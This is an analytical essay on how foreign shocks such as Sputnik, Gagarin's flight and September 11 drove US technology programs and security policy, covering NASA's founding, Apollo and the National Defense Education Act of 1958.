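# Foreign Technological Shocks That Spurred Acceleration: Sputnik, the Missile Gap and 9/11

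## How a threat from abroad changes policy at home

Since 1945, the United States has several times responded to a shock from abroad by spending heavily on a technology, giving its security agencies wider powers, or loosening the checks on both. The amount of harm an event does has not reliably predicted the reaction. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, killed no one, but a race in rockets and science followed. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radiation across Europe, and Western countries grew more cautious about nuclear power. Both events came from the same rival and involved a technology that the West was also building. Scholars have written more about how large such reactions are and how long they last than about why fear leads to a race in one case and to caution in another. The question matters in practice because nobody can say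 with confidence what Washington would do if it blamed China for a crisis involving artificial intelligence.

A foreign-attributed shock is a sudden event that a country's leaders or press blame on or credit to a foreign rival, rightly or wrongly. Attribution here means the judgment about who caused the event and how confidently people hold that judgment. The definition includes mistaken attributions because legislators vote on what they believe at the time, and a mistaken belief can help a bill advance as much as a correct one.

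A threat may be easier to act on when it has a foreign culprit. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) compares how American politicians talk about China and climate change. Warnings about China helped to pass the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Decades of warnings about the climate have produced far less legislation than advocates wanted, which Rosenberg attributes partly to the lack of a single antagonist. But climate change is also a much more partisan issue than China, which may explain most of the gap, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

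### Four kinds of shock

A rival's technical feat frightens people because of what it implies. Sputnik did no damage, but a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a warhead between continents. The natural remedy is to match the feat quickly, which favors a crash program, in which the government spends heavily to reach a technical goal faster than normal planning would allow.

An attack, such as Pearl Harbor or the hijackings of September 11, 2001, leaves victims and an enemy. The public wants protection and punishment, and the measures that promise them mostly give the government power to watch people, detain them, and use force. Some of those powers are used against people at home who resemble the enemy. Rosenberg gives the internment camps that followed Pearl Harbor as an example.

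A rival's accident is harder to interpret. People may conclude that the technology is dangerous everywhere, or that the rival is careless and their own version is safe. Their conclusion depends a good deal on who they are. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which was not a rival of the West, Americans and Europeans reopened their debates about nuclear power and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

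In theft or espionage, unlike the other three, the suspect may be a colleague. The usual remedies are secrecy, vetting and restrictions on who may work on what, and these can slow the research they protect. New information may also change how an event is classified. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, looked like a technical feat. It also looked like theft once Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed in January 1950 to passing secrets to Moscow.

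### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published the most widely used account of how stalled proposals become law, after interviewing people who worked on health care and transportation policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less independently. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains the solutions that specialists inside and outside government have developed, and the political stream contains the political conditions that help or hinder an issue. A policy window is a short period when someone can join all three and get a stalled proposal passed. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and money into a solution, then persuade others that it answers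 a current problem.

The BUILD Act of 2018 is a small example. It created a federal agency that finances investment in poorer countries. One of its backers was Representative Ted Yoho, who said he had run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid. In a remark that Rosenberg quotes, Yoho said his change of heart was "all about China." Members who wanted humanitarian aid and members who wanted to counter Beijing could vote for the same bill. Worry about China had been building for years, and no single event opened the policy window. Kingdon allowed for gradual openings as well as sudden ones.

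His account predicts that most policies adopted after a shock will have been proposed before it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so the solution has to exist already. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of September 11, fits this pattern, since many of its provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years. If this is right, the content of a response depends less on what the event revealed than on whose proposals were ready.

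It is less certain how well the account holds for national security. Zahariadis's *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams* uses US national security policy to test whether policy can change when a window never closes. If a window stayed open for years, officials would have time to design something new, and having a proposal ready would matter less. Most of the evidence also comes from other policy areas. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, of which 27 percent dealt with health, 25 percent with governance and 13 percent with the environment. Defense and foreign relations fall in a catch-all category of 19 percent, along with agriculture and emergency services. DeLeo and colleagues also repeat an older complaint that scholars in this field use the same terms without agreeing on definitions. Kingdon's streams are a good guide to where to look,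 but it would be a mistake to treat them as a tested law.

### Focusing events

Kingdon used the phrase "focusing event" for several things at once: a disaster, a symbol that catches on, even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it. In his definition a potential focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm may come, falls on a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. The word "potential" matters. As Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concedes, nobody can tell how strongly an event focused attention until its effects have appeared, for which he has usually allowed two years. (Sputnik qualifies only through the clause about harm to come.)

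His work on the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil on the Alaskan coast in 1989, illustrates the idea. After the spill, environmental groups testified before Congress more often and tended to name particular spills. Oil company representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. Both sides evidently understood that the spill helped the environmental groups.

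Birkland expects a burst of explanations and proposals in the first days, much wider than the causes of the event justify, and then a narrowing as people notice the costs and legal obstacles. Groups that want change therefore hurry, while their opponents need only delay. He once thought that a disaster made the causes of a problem clearer, but by 2019 he had largely abandoned that view. A big enough event becomes a symbol, and each group gives it the meaning that suits its plans. The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport screeners and through cockpit doors that did not lock, yet the aviation security debate that followed covered many other ideas, most of them already familiar to specialists. Events close together add to the effect. The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of the hijackings, and each made the other more frightening, although nobody then knew whether they were connected.

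None of this guarantees a new policy, and events sometimes get credit for changes that began without them. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that the civilian nuclear option in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974. Many people instead attribute the end of nuclear power's growth there to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

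### The ratchet effect

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, examines what remains after a crisis ends. It divides a crisis into five stages: ordinary growth of government, a sudden expansion, a plateau, a retrenchment, and ordinary growth again. The ratchet effect is the tendency of the retrenchment to stop partway.

A ratchet requires that government suddenly grow larger than it would have been had its pre-crisis growth continued, then shrink substantially, but remain above that earlier trend indefinitely. An agency that outlives the emergency is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the government might have created it anyway. The size of government can refer to its spending or its authority, and Higgs mainly had in mind authority over economic decisions. A government that drafts soldiers takes on a new kind of authority, whereas one that hires more of them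 at market wages is spending more on an old task.

Higgs argued that government expands in a crisis by hiding the costs. Paying volunteers enough to fill an army would require taxes that voters could see and resent, whereas a draft puts much of the cost on the draftees, where it appears in no budget. He gave several reasons why the retrenchment afterward is incomplete: agencies acquire clients who defend them, court precedents remain, and people stop objecting to a new power after living under it without the disasters its opponents predicted. He put most weight on this change of belief. Federal purchasing is a modest example of incomplete retrenchment. The government began using its contracts to promote social and economic aims during the New Deal and the Second World War, and continued for decades after those emergencies ended.

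After a foreign shock, then, one should expect emergency powers to shrink but not return to the old path. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is meant to prevent this. Higgs studied the world wars and the Great Depression, however, so we need the cases to test whether surveillance powers or weapons programs behave like price controls. The ratchet is also hard to measure because nobody can observe T. A historian who thinks government was going to grow quickly anyway will draw T steeply and may find no ratchet.

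### Threat inflation

Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. This is the usual definition, and the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes it. Cato, a libertarian think tank, favors a restrained foreign policy and applies the label freely. It is hard to establish what a disinterested analysis would justify, because intelligence about a rival is nearly always ambiguous and a cautious official may honestly prefer to assume the worst.

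Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- Officials make claims beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
- They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- They apply a looser standard to alarming intelligence than to reassuring intelligence.
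- They argue in a circle, for instance by citing a regime's hostility as proof of its weapons and the weapons as proof of its hostility.

Even so, the signs do not prove a leader's motive. Rosenberg distinguishes knowing exaggeration from what she calls threat emphasis, in which a leader sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear so that others will see it too. The two can look identical to an outside observer.

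They may also have similar consequences. In 1947 President Harry Truman wanted money to protect Greece and Turkey from communist pressure, and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people." Truman described a global communist threat and got the money. His opponents then asked why he was not doing more against the communists in China. In 1948 he approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists, which he expected to be wasted, to save his program for Europe. The Nationalists lost the civil war the next year, and the charge that Democrats had "lost China" still worried Lyndon Johnson when he chose to stay in Vietnam.

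Public estimates of the danger are likely to exceed what insiders believe, and to fall slowly. Understating a threat usually hurts politicians more than overstating it, though not always. Mitt Romney was mocked in 2012 for calling Russia the country's greatest geopolitical foe. National unity seems to fade faster than the fear. Rosenberg cites research in which an external threat sometimes raised a president's approval for only a week or two.

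Scholars disagree about how much a shock itself contributes to the exaggeration of threats. Kaufmann, who studied the case for invading Iraq, thought the atmosphere after September 11 may have made the public less skeptical, but four of the five causes he identified were standing features of American politics, such as the president's control over intelligence. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* traces the exaggeration to American power, which allows leaders to take on expansive goals abroad. In both accounts, the inclination to exaggerate exists before the shock, which provides an occasion for it.

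### What to ask of each case

All four ideas help to explain why governments act after a shock, and what they leave behind. Taken alone, none of them says whether a government will speed a technology up or slow it down. A policy window admits a moratorium as easily as a moonshot, and regulators can ratchet too. The direction has to come from the details, so the same questions apply to every episode:

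1. What happened, and whom did people at the time hold responsible?
2. What did insiders know? Classified estimates, and the dissents within them, often differed from what officials said in public.
3. What did the public believe? A wide gap between this answer and the previous one is a reason to suspect threat inflation, though secrecy alone can produce it.
4. Whose proposals were ready, and how long had they been waiting?
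5. What did the government build or enact?
6. Which kinds of scrutiny fell, and which rose? Scrutiny covers the checks that legislators, courts, auditors, scientists and the press place on a program or a power, and a shock can weaken one while it strengthens another.
7. What lasted, compared with what would probably have existed anyway?

### The problem of choosing famous cases

Sputnik and September 11 are famous largely because so much followed from them. Cases chosen for their outcomes cannot show how often a shock leads to a large response. If ten shocks had led to crash programs, the rate would be about 83 percent out of twelve shocks but only 5 percent out of two hundred. Estimating the real rate requires counting the shocks that did not lead to a large response, and there is no agreed count of those.

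There are hints that many foreign shocks pass without changing policy. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy toward Myanmar, argues that windows in foreign policy vary in size and may be harder to use than the success stories imply. Birkland admits that researchers who study focusing events tend to work on subjects where disasters are common, and so may themselves be choosing cases by outcome. The Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States in early 2023 was sudden, rare and visible to everyone at once, but Rosenberg mentions it only to suggest that a more threatening incident might one day make the danger vivid enough to bring the parties together.

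Famous cases can still show how a response came about. If a bill's text was written before the event that supposedly inspired it, the event did not produce the text, even if many speeches linked the two. Cases can also show that officials had an estimate that contradicted their public claims, whether or not the episode was typical. But they cannot show how likely a foreign shock is to spur acceleration. Chernobyl helps somewhat, because it was a large shock that led to caution, but it differs from Sputnik in several ways. It killed people, the technology failed whereas Sputnik had worked, and American nuclear power had been in decline for years before the reactor exploded. Any of these differences might explain why the responses differed.

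## Sputnik, NASA and the Moon program

Both superpowers had promised to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a cooperative research effort that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union did it first, on October 4, 1957. Sputnik was a polished metal sphere, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, that carried a radio transmitter. The rocket that launched it worried people because it was a modified R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that had first flown successfully in August.

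The launch did not surprise American intelligence. Six days later, CIA Director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that analysts had expected the Soviets to be able to orbit a satellite from November of that year. The United States could also have gone first. In September 1956 the Army's Jupiter-C rocket climbed 682 miles in a test, high enough to release a satellite. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, officials had warned the rocket's designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose cone. Eisenhower had assigned the satellite project to a Navy team with a new rocket, Vanguard, because he wanted to avoid disrupting work on military missiles and to let American scientists share their data freely with other countries.

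### From "one small ball" to NASA

On October 9, Eisenhower told 245 reporters that the satellite raised his apprehensions "not one iota" and called it "one small ball in the air" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). He conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, but this did little to help him. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Soviets had "the ultimate weapon." According to NASA's history of the period, many people took the president's calm as proof that he was out of touch.

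Sputnik 2 followed on November 3, with 1,118 pounds of payload and a dog named Laika. The American reaction to the first satellite may have helped prompt the launch. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) reports that Soviet leaders had considered the first satellite a scientific amusement, and that the outcry in the American press convinced them to go ahead with the second. Erik Conway, a NASA historian interviewed for the article, adds that the Soviets needed bigger rockets partly because their warheads were heavier. Americans had better electronics and could build smaller warheads, so the rocket size that looked like a Soviet lead was partly a result of less advanced technology.

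On November 7 Eisenhower went on television and named James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the first special assistant to the president for science and technology. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on November 25. One of his aides later said that Johnson had begun planning them on the night of the launch. He held them in a subcommittee he chaired, which kept Stuart Symington, a rival for the 1960 presidential nomination, from running them. The subcommittee heard 73 witnesses over several weeks. John Hagen, the head of Vanguard, testified that he could have beaten Sputnik if the project had been given higher priority, and that he had asked for this in 1955 but received no answer. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, testified that the rocket programs had not sped up since Sputnik because they did not need to, which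 Johnson took as complacency.

On December 6 the Vanguard rocket rose about a yard, fell back and exploded, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik." The Army team, which had received permission in November to prepare a backup, put Explorer 1 into orbit on January 31, 1958. Readings from its radiation detector, built by the physicist James Van Allen, and from a later Explorer revealed the belts of radiation around the earth. The Soviet satellites had produced no comparable discovery, as supporters of Eisenhower's slower approach quickly pointed out.

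Reorganizing the American space effort took longer than launching a rocket. On February 7, 1958, the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and put all military space projects under it to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing. ARPA later paid for the computer network from which the internet grew. The government had not yet decided who should run civilian space work. The American Rocket Society had asked for a civilian agency within two weeks of Sputnik, and by April, according to the history of the Mercury program on American Spacecraft, there were 29 bills and resolutions on how to organize the effort. Some senators wanted to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had no experience with it.

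Eisenhower had spoken publicly about a civilian agency in November, but in private he was unenthusiastic. On February 4 he told Republican leaders that he would leave space with the Defense Department, and that he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, where the country had no enemies. Killian and his fellow science advisers changed his mind by arguing that military control would narrow the research and make all American space activity look military. On March 5 they recommended building the new agency out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915, and the president agreed at once. Johnson insisted on a strong White House policy council, which Eisenhower accepted on July 7 after Johnson suggested that the president chair it. Both houses passed the final bill unanimously, and Eisenhower signed it on July 29. When the National Aeronautics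 and Space Administration opened on October 1, 1958, it had 8,240 staff, of whom 8,000 came from the old committee, and about $340 million, according to NASA's account of its founding.

Kingdon's idea that solutions exist before the event that calls for them fits this year quite well. The Army already had its rocket and the aeronautics committee had its laboratories, but the agency's legal form was new and took ten months of argument. In *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, Shanahan (2014) goes further, arguing that Sputnik had no effect on policies already in place. That is persuasive for missiles and reconnaissance, which Eisenhower had been pursuing for years, but harder to accept for NASA, because four months after Sputnik he still preferred to leave space with the military.

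Scrutiny increased in several ways during these months. The Senate and the House each set up a space committee, scientists gained regular access to the president, and the civilian program worked in the open. But scrutiny of spending weakened. Eisenhower told his advisers he did not want to spend money merely because the public was pressing for it, yet the defense budget rose by about $2 billion. The increase was due partly to Sputnik and partly to the Gaither report, an alarming secret study of American defenses that leaked that winter. Eisenhower also accepted the National Defense Education Act, despite his earlier unease about a federal role in education.

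### What Eisenhower could not say

A country controls the air above its territory, but in 1957 nobody had settled whether that control reached into orbit. The question mattered to Eisenhower because he wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space. According to a 1955 policy paper reproduced by The Space Review, a panel of his science advisers recommended that year that the government launch a very small satellite and re-examine the law on "Freedom of Space." If a harmless scientific satellite crossed borders first and nobody complained, the United States could then send a spy satellite.

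Sputnik set the precedent Eisenhower wanted for flying satellites over other countries. On October 8 Quarles told the president that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn," and Eisenhower responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles told the National Security Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation without a single protest. The administration could not say any of this in public, since that would have drawn attention to its plan to use the precedent for reconnaissance.

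Eisenhower made the remark about "one small ball" when a reporter, May Craig, asked whether satellites would have immense significance for the surveillance of other countries. He replied that they would not at that time, that useful pictures from orbit were a long way off, and that the Soviets had put up only one small ball. He had asked Quarles about this use of satellites the day before, and the Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite. On February 7, 1958, the day the Defense Department created ARPA, Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, brought Eisenhower a faster option. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) describes a satellite that would circle the earth three times, take photographs and eject a recoverable capsule, without sending radio signals. The resulting program, Corona, recovered its first film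 from orbit in August 1960.

Eisenhower also kept the U-2 flights secret. Since 1956 these American aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. They had covered only part of the country, but the pictures gave him reason to think that the Soviets were not deploying ICBMs. Dulles urged him to tell the public that such photography was possible. Eisenhower refused because he would not put the flights at risk. He wrote to a friend that he knew things that "would do much to allay the fears of our own people."

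Secrecy protected Eisenhower's reputation as well as his sources. On October 8 Quarles told him there was no doubt that the Army's Redstone could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The next day a reporter asked about a senator's claim that the Navy could launch a satellite right away. Eisenhower replied that the senator must have information he himself lacked. He then brought up the other services himself, saying that they claimed they could have launched one sooner but might not know all the problems the Navy had met. He was right about the danger but less than candid about how the United States had come second. Contrary to the usual picture of threat inflation, the president, who was the best-informed man in the country, played the threat down, while the loudest warnings came from people who had not seen his evidence.

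### Alarm in Washington, calm in Milwaukee

In October 1958 Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, described to a seminar of officials what polls had found after the first Sputnik. He noted that on the morning after the launch, *The New York Times* ran an unusual three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. Most Americans, he said, had reacted more like the Milwaukee paper. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of his talk, paraphrases the poll questions and gives no sample sizes.

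| Poll | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion Research Corporation | Not stated | 13% thought the US had fallen dangerously behind; 36% thought it was behind but would catch up; 46% thought it was at least level |
| Gallup | People in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the US to make the next great scientific advance |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | People in Baltimore | 54% had no idea how the Soviets had managed it; about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was |
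| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | People in Minnesota | 65% thought the US could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |

The Minnesotans were too optimistic by about three months. In Baltimore, the share who understood what a satellite was hardly changed after the launch, despite an enormous amount of popular science writing. Two months after the launch, only an estimated 4 percent of Americans had seen either Sputnik in the sky. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington. Officials had judged the public's mood by the volume of news coverage and by what commentators said, and their own worried statements then added to the confusion. One observer he cited, the journalist Samuel Lubell, disagreed, having found misgivings in New Jersey beneath apparent unconcern.

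Many later accounts describe something much closer to panic. An Eisenhower Library web page describes Americans reacting with "a great deal of fear", and NASA's web page *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect. Historians are similarly divided. Robert Divine thought Eisenhower's restraint was wise, but faulted him for failing to convince the American people that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority of Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, some sincerely and others because they saw that the president was vulnerable.

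At least one contemporary source offers only thin evidence of panic. The introductory note to the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) describes "near-hysteria in the United States," but NASA wrote that note when it reprinted the report decades later. The report itself assesses opinion abroad. It mentions that foreigners had noticed American "public anxiety" and that this made America's friends more nervous, but it includes no poll of Americans. Foreign observers, like officials in Washington, were probably reading American newspapers.

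*Eisenhower for Our Time* describes a survey by Claude Robinson in which 95 percent of Americans had heard of Sputnik, 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 percent thought the country was at least even with the Soviet Union or likely to catch up soon. The survey may not be independent support for Michael's account. Robinson ran the Opinion Research Corporation, and the 80 percent is close to the sum of two of Michael's figures, so the two sources may well describe the same survey. Eisenhower's approval ratings do not settle how the public reacted to Sputnik either. They fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November in Gallup's polls, but the economy was weakening and he had sent troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock. Robinson thought the decline had come before Sputnik. When approval reached 49 percent the following April, Time blamed the recession.

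The polls are enough to reject the idea of mass panic in October 1957. They are weaker evidence about December, after a second, heavier Sputnik and the televised explosion of Vanguard, and several covered only a single city or state. Still, Congress created NASA unanimously while most voters, as far as anyone can tell, expected the country to catch up. For Congress to act, it was enough that lawmakers and journalists believed the public was frightened.

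### Gagarin, the Bay of Pigs and Kennedy's deadline

Eisenhower never agreed to an all-out race. NASA announced a program called Apollo in July 1960, but Eisenhower left office without approving a landing on the Moon, and in March 1961 his successor, John F. Kennedy, also put off a decision. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. Five days later about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days.

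On April 20 Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson, his choice to chair the space council, to find a program in which the United States could beat the Soviets. Von Braun advised that a Moon landing offered the best chance. The Soviets could probably win any contest that relied on existing rockets, but a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither side had. On May 25, shortly after Alan Shepard became the first American in space, Kennedy told Congress that the nation should commit itself to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. He said the new space effort would cost an additional $7 billion to $9 billion over five years.

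It is hard to say how much the Bay of Pigs contributed. Gagarin's flight might have been enough on its own, and it gave Kennedy a reason to choose space in particular. The failed invasion gave him another reason to want a success of some kind. The hijackings and the anthrax letters reinforced each other in a similar way in 2001, although one of the two shocks in 1961 was an American blunder.

*Moonshot*, a working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023), reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966 in dollars of the time, or from about 0.9 percent of federal spending to 4.4 percent. Employment at NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Congress, which had argued for months about the agency's structure in 1958, approved the first money for the landing in the summer of 1961 with little opposition. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner,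 had doubted the scientific value of sending people into space, but science was not the reason for going. Congress still kept some check on the program, and in 1963 it cut NASA's budget request by about a tenth.

The Soviet Union was less committed to the space race than Americans supposed. In a declassified estimate reposted by The Black Vault, the CIA put total Soviet spending on space through fiscal 1964 at $6 billion to $10 billion, compared with about $16 billion for the United States. Much of the uncertainty arose because analysts were unsure when the Soviets planned to land on the Moon. Moscow did not formally adopt a Moon landing as a goal until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech.

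Apollo did not permanently raise NASA's share of federal spending, though the agency and its centers remained. The share had fallen to 1.92 percent by 1970, and from 1975 to the end of the century it ranged from 0.75 to 1 percent, roughly its 1961 level.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire inside their Apollo capsule during a launch rehearsal in Florida. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA had not classified the test as hazardous. The agency's head, James Webb, persuaded President Johnson to let NASA investigate itself, and most members of the review board were NASA employees.

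The board's report, delivered that April, was nonetheless severe. The board could not identify the source of the spark with certainty, though it thought an electrical arc was most likely. It was much clearer about why three people had died. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The cabin contained a great deal of flammable material and vulnerable wiring, and its inner hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. The board also criticized the design, workmanship and quality control. North American Aviation, the contractor, had delivered the capsule in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and another 623 change orders followed.

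These numbers suggest that the program was rushed, but the board did not name Kennedy's deadline as a cause, and not every fatal choice came from haste. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules, partly because a two-gas system would have weighed more, and years without a fire had made the practice seem safe. The deadline probably contributed less directly, by encouraging managers to fix each defect while continuing toward launch, when the number of defects was itself a reason to stop.

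Outsiders had little chance to point this out. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, led a review of North American and sent the company harsh criticism of its delays, costs and workmanship. Congress learned of the review only after the fire, when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it, and a Senate committee later criticized NASA for not disclosing it. The congressional space committees had existed for nine years by then, but they depended on NASA to tell them what to investigate.

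No Apollo crew flew until October 1968. In the meantime, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad. NASA still landed two men on the Moon in July 1969, more than five months before its deadline. The schedule evidently had room for a long pause, although the pause delayed the program less than it might have because the lunar lander and the Saturn V rocket were also late.

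### What the spending did for the economy

It is difficult to test the common assumption among politicians who want a new "moonshot" that Apollo paid for itself by making the whole economy more inventive. NASA gave its contracts to firms and places that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. To get around this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of their study, used declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space technology after Sputnik to list what spaceflight required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties had been working on them before NASA existed. Because the list was based on the Soviet program, it did not depend on NASA's choice of contractors. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared how those industries and places fared with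 others before and after the space race.

In an interview published by the American Economic Association (*Technological spillovers*, 2025), Kantor put the favored industries' gains in employment, output and capital at 35 to 50 percent. But the researchers found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and little sign that firms became more productive, even by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, puts the typical figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents. Kantor thinks the program mostly sped up the development of existing ideas.

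The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate changed a lot in revision. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put the return at $1.60 per dollar, about the same as other government spending. Both versions report no local spillovers. The study is limited to manufacturing and to NASA's contractors, which leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and any benefits abroad. The two economists said in 2023 that this probably made their estimates of technological spillovers too low.

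Government research in general seems to do much better. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied major changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since World War II and estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense research. The two results can both be true because Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity across the whole business sector, over decades and over many kinds of research, whereas Apollo spent most of its money on engineering for a single purpose. The average return on public research is therefore a poor guide to the return on a race to one target, and Apollo gives little reason to expect a crash program to enrich the country as a side effect.

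## The National Defense Education Act of 1958

Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act five weeks after he signed the law that created NASA. The act put federal money into student loans, school laboratories, language teaching and graduate study. According to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*, the Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in each of the three previous Congresses, but all of them had died in the House.

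### The clerk's memo

Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, described the deadlock in an interview for the Senate Historical Office, *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). The education lobbies mainly wanted money for teachers' pay and for school buildings to accommodate the baby boom. The Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, opposed them, and McClure joked that its three Rs were "Reds, race, and religion." Opponents warned of federal control over what schools taught. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, would propose an amendment against racial discrimination, and the bill would lose its support. Catholics wanted help for church schools, which Protestant groups resisted. A bill that survived these disputes could still die in Graham Barden's House education committee or in Howard Smith's Rules Committee, which could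 keep it from reaching the floor.

After Sputnik, McClure sent a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, proposing that they present an education bill as a defense measure. Race had made it hard for a senator from Alabama to do much about education, and defense gave Hill a way around the issue. Hill had been in Europe during the launch, so McClure had the memo placed on top of Hill's telephone messages. The argument was not new. The committee had been hearing about Soviet scientific training for some time, and Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* includes a November 1956 *Parents' Magazine* article about a coming "brains race." McClure was proud to have seen the opportunity first, but he admitted that somebody else probably had the same idea a week later.

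Hill's staff then asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed. They had a list by mid-December and a bill by January. Carl Elliott, another Alabama Democrat, chaired the education subcommittee in the House, and the two staffs worked together by telephone and at a meeting in Montgomery. The Eisenhower administration consulted many of the same people and produced a similar bill, parts of which Hill's committee adopted. At the hearings the committee called famous scientists, including Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and was a useful witness against the charge of socialism. Barden's committee, where earlier bills had failed, sent this one to the full House in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, 1958).

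Another of Elliott's tactics was to let the debate narrow to whether college students should get scholarships or loans. The bill offered scholarships, which many House members considered a waste of money. The House rejected them and passed the rest of the bill. McClure doubted that anyone had read the other titles. If he was right, the argument over scholarships drew scrutiny away from most of the bill.

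McClure closely fits Kingdon's model of the policy entrepreneur, but the law was more than an old bill with a new name. It supported laboratories and languages, which were easier to justify on defense grounds, and Hill's staff put together much of that package after the launch. It left out the general school construction program and general teacher raises that the lobbies had been waiting for. McClure remembered people "fretting in the streets," but polls from 1957 showed little sign of it.

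### What Congress authorized

In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Congress set most of the sums for four fiscal years, from 1959 to 1962:

| Title | Purpose | Amount authorized over four years |
|---|---|---|
| II | Loans to college students | $295 million, plus up to $25 million to help colleges pay their share |
| III | Equipment and state supervisors for science, mathematics and modern languages in schools | $300 million |
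| IV | Graduate fellowships | 5,500 fellowships, with no fixed sum |
| V | Testing, guidance and training for counselors | $88 million |
| VI | Language and area studies | Up to $61 million |
| VII | Research on television, film and radio in teaching | $18 million |
| VIII | Vocational training for technicians | $60 million |
| IX and X | Scientific information, school statistics and administration | No fixed sum |

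The fixed sums come to at most $847 million. Published totals vary, and some disagreement is unavoidable because some titles were open-ended. The fellowships were probably the largest open-ended item. They would have cost about $78 million more, before allowances for dependents, if every fellow had stayed for the maximum of three years and every university had received the maximum payment. Some of that money would have been due after 1962. A total somewhat above $900 million is therefore plausible. These were authorizations, which permit Congress to provide money later but do not provide it. The fixed part averaged about $212 million a year, compared with the roughly $340 million that NASA had when it opened.

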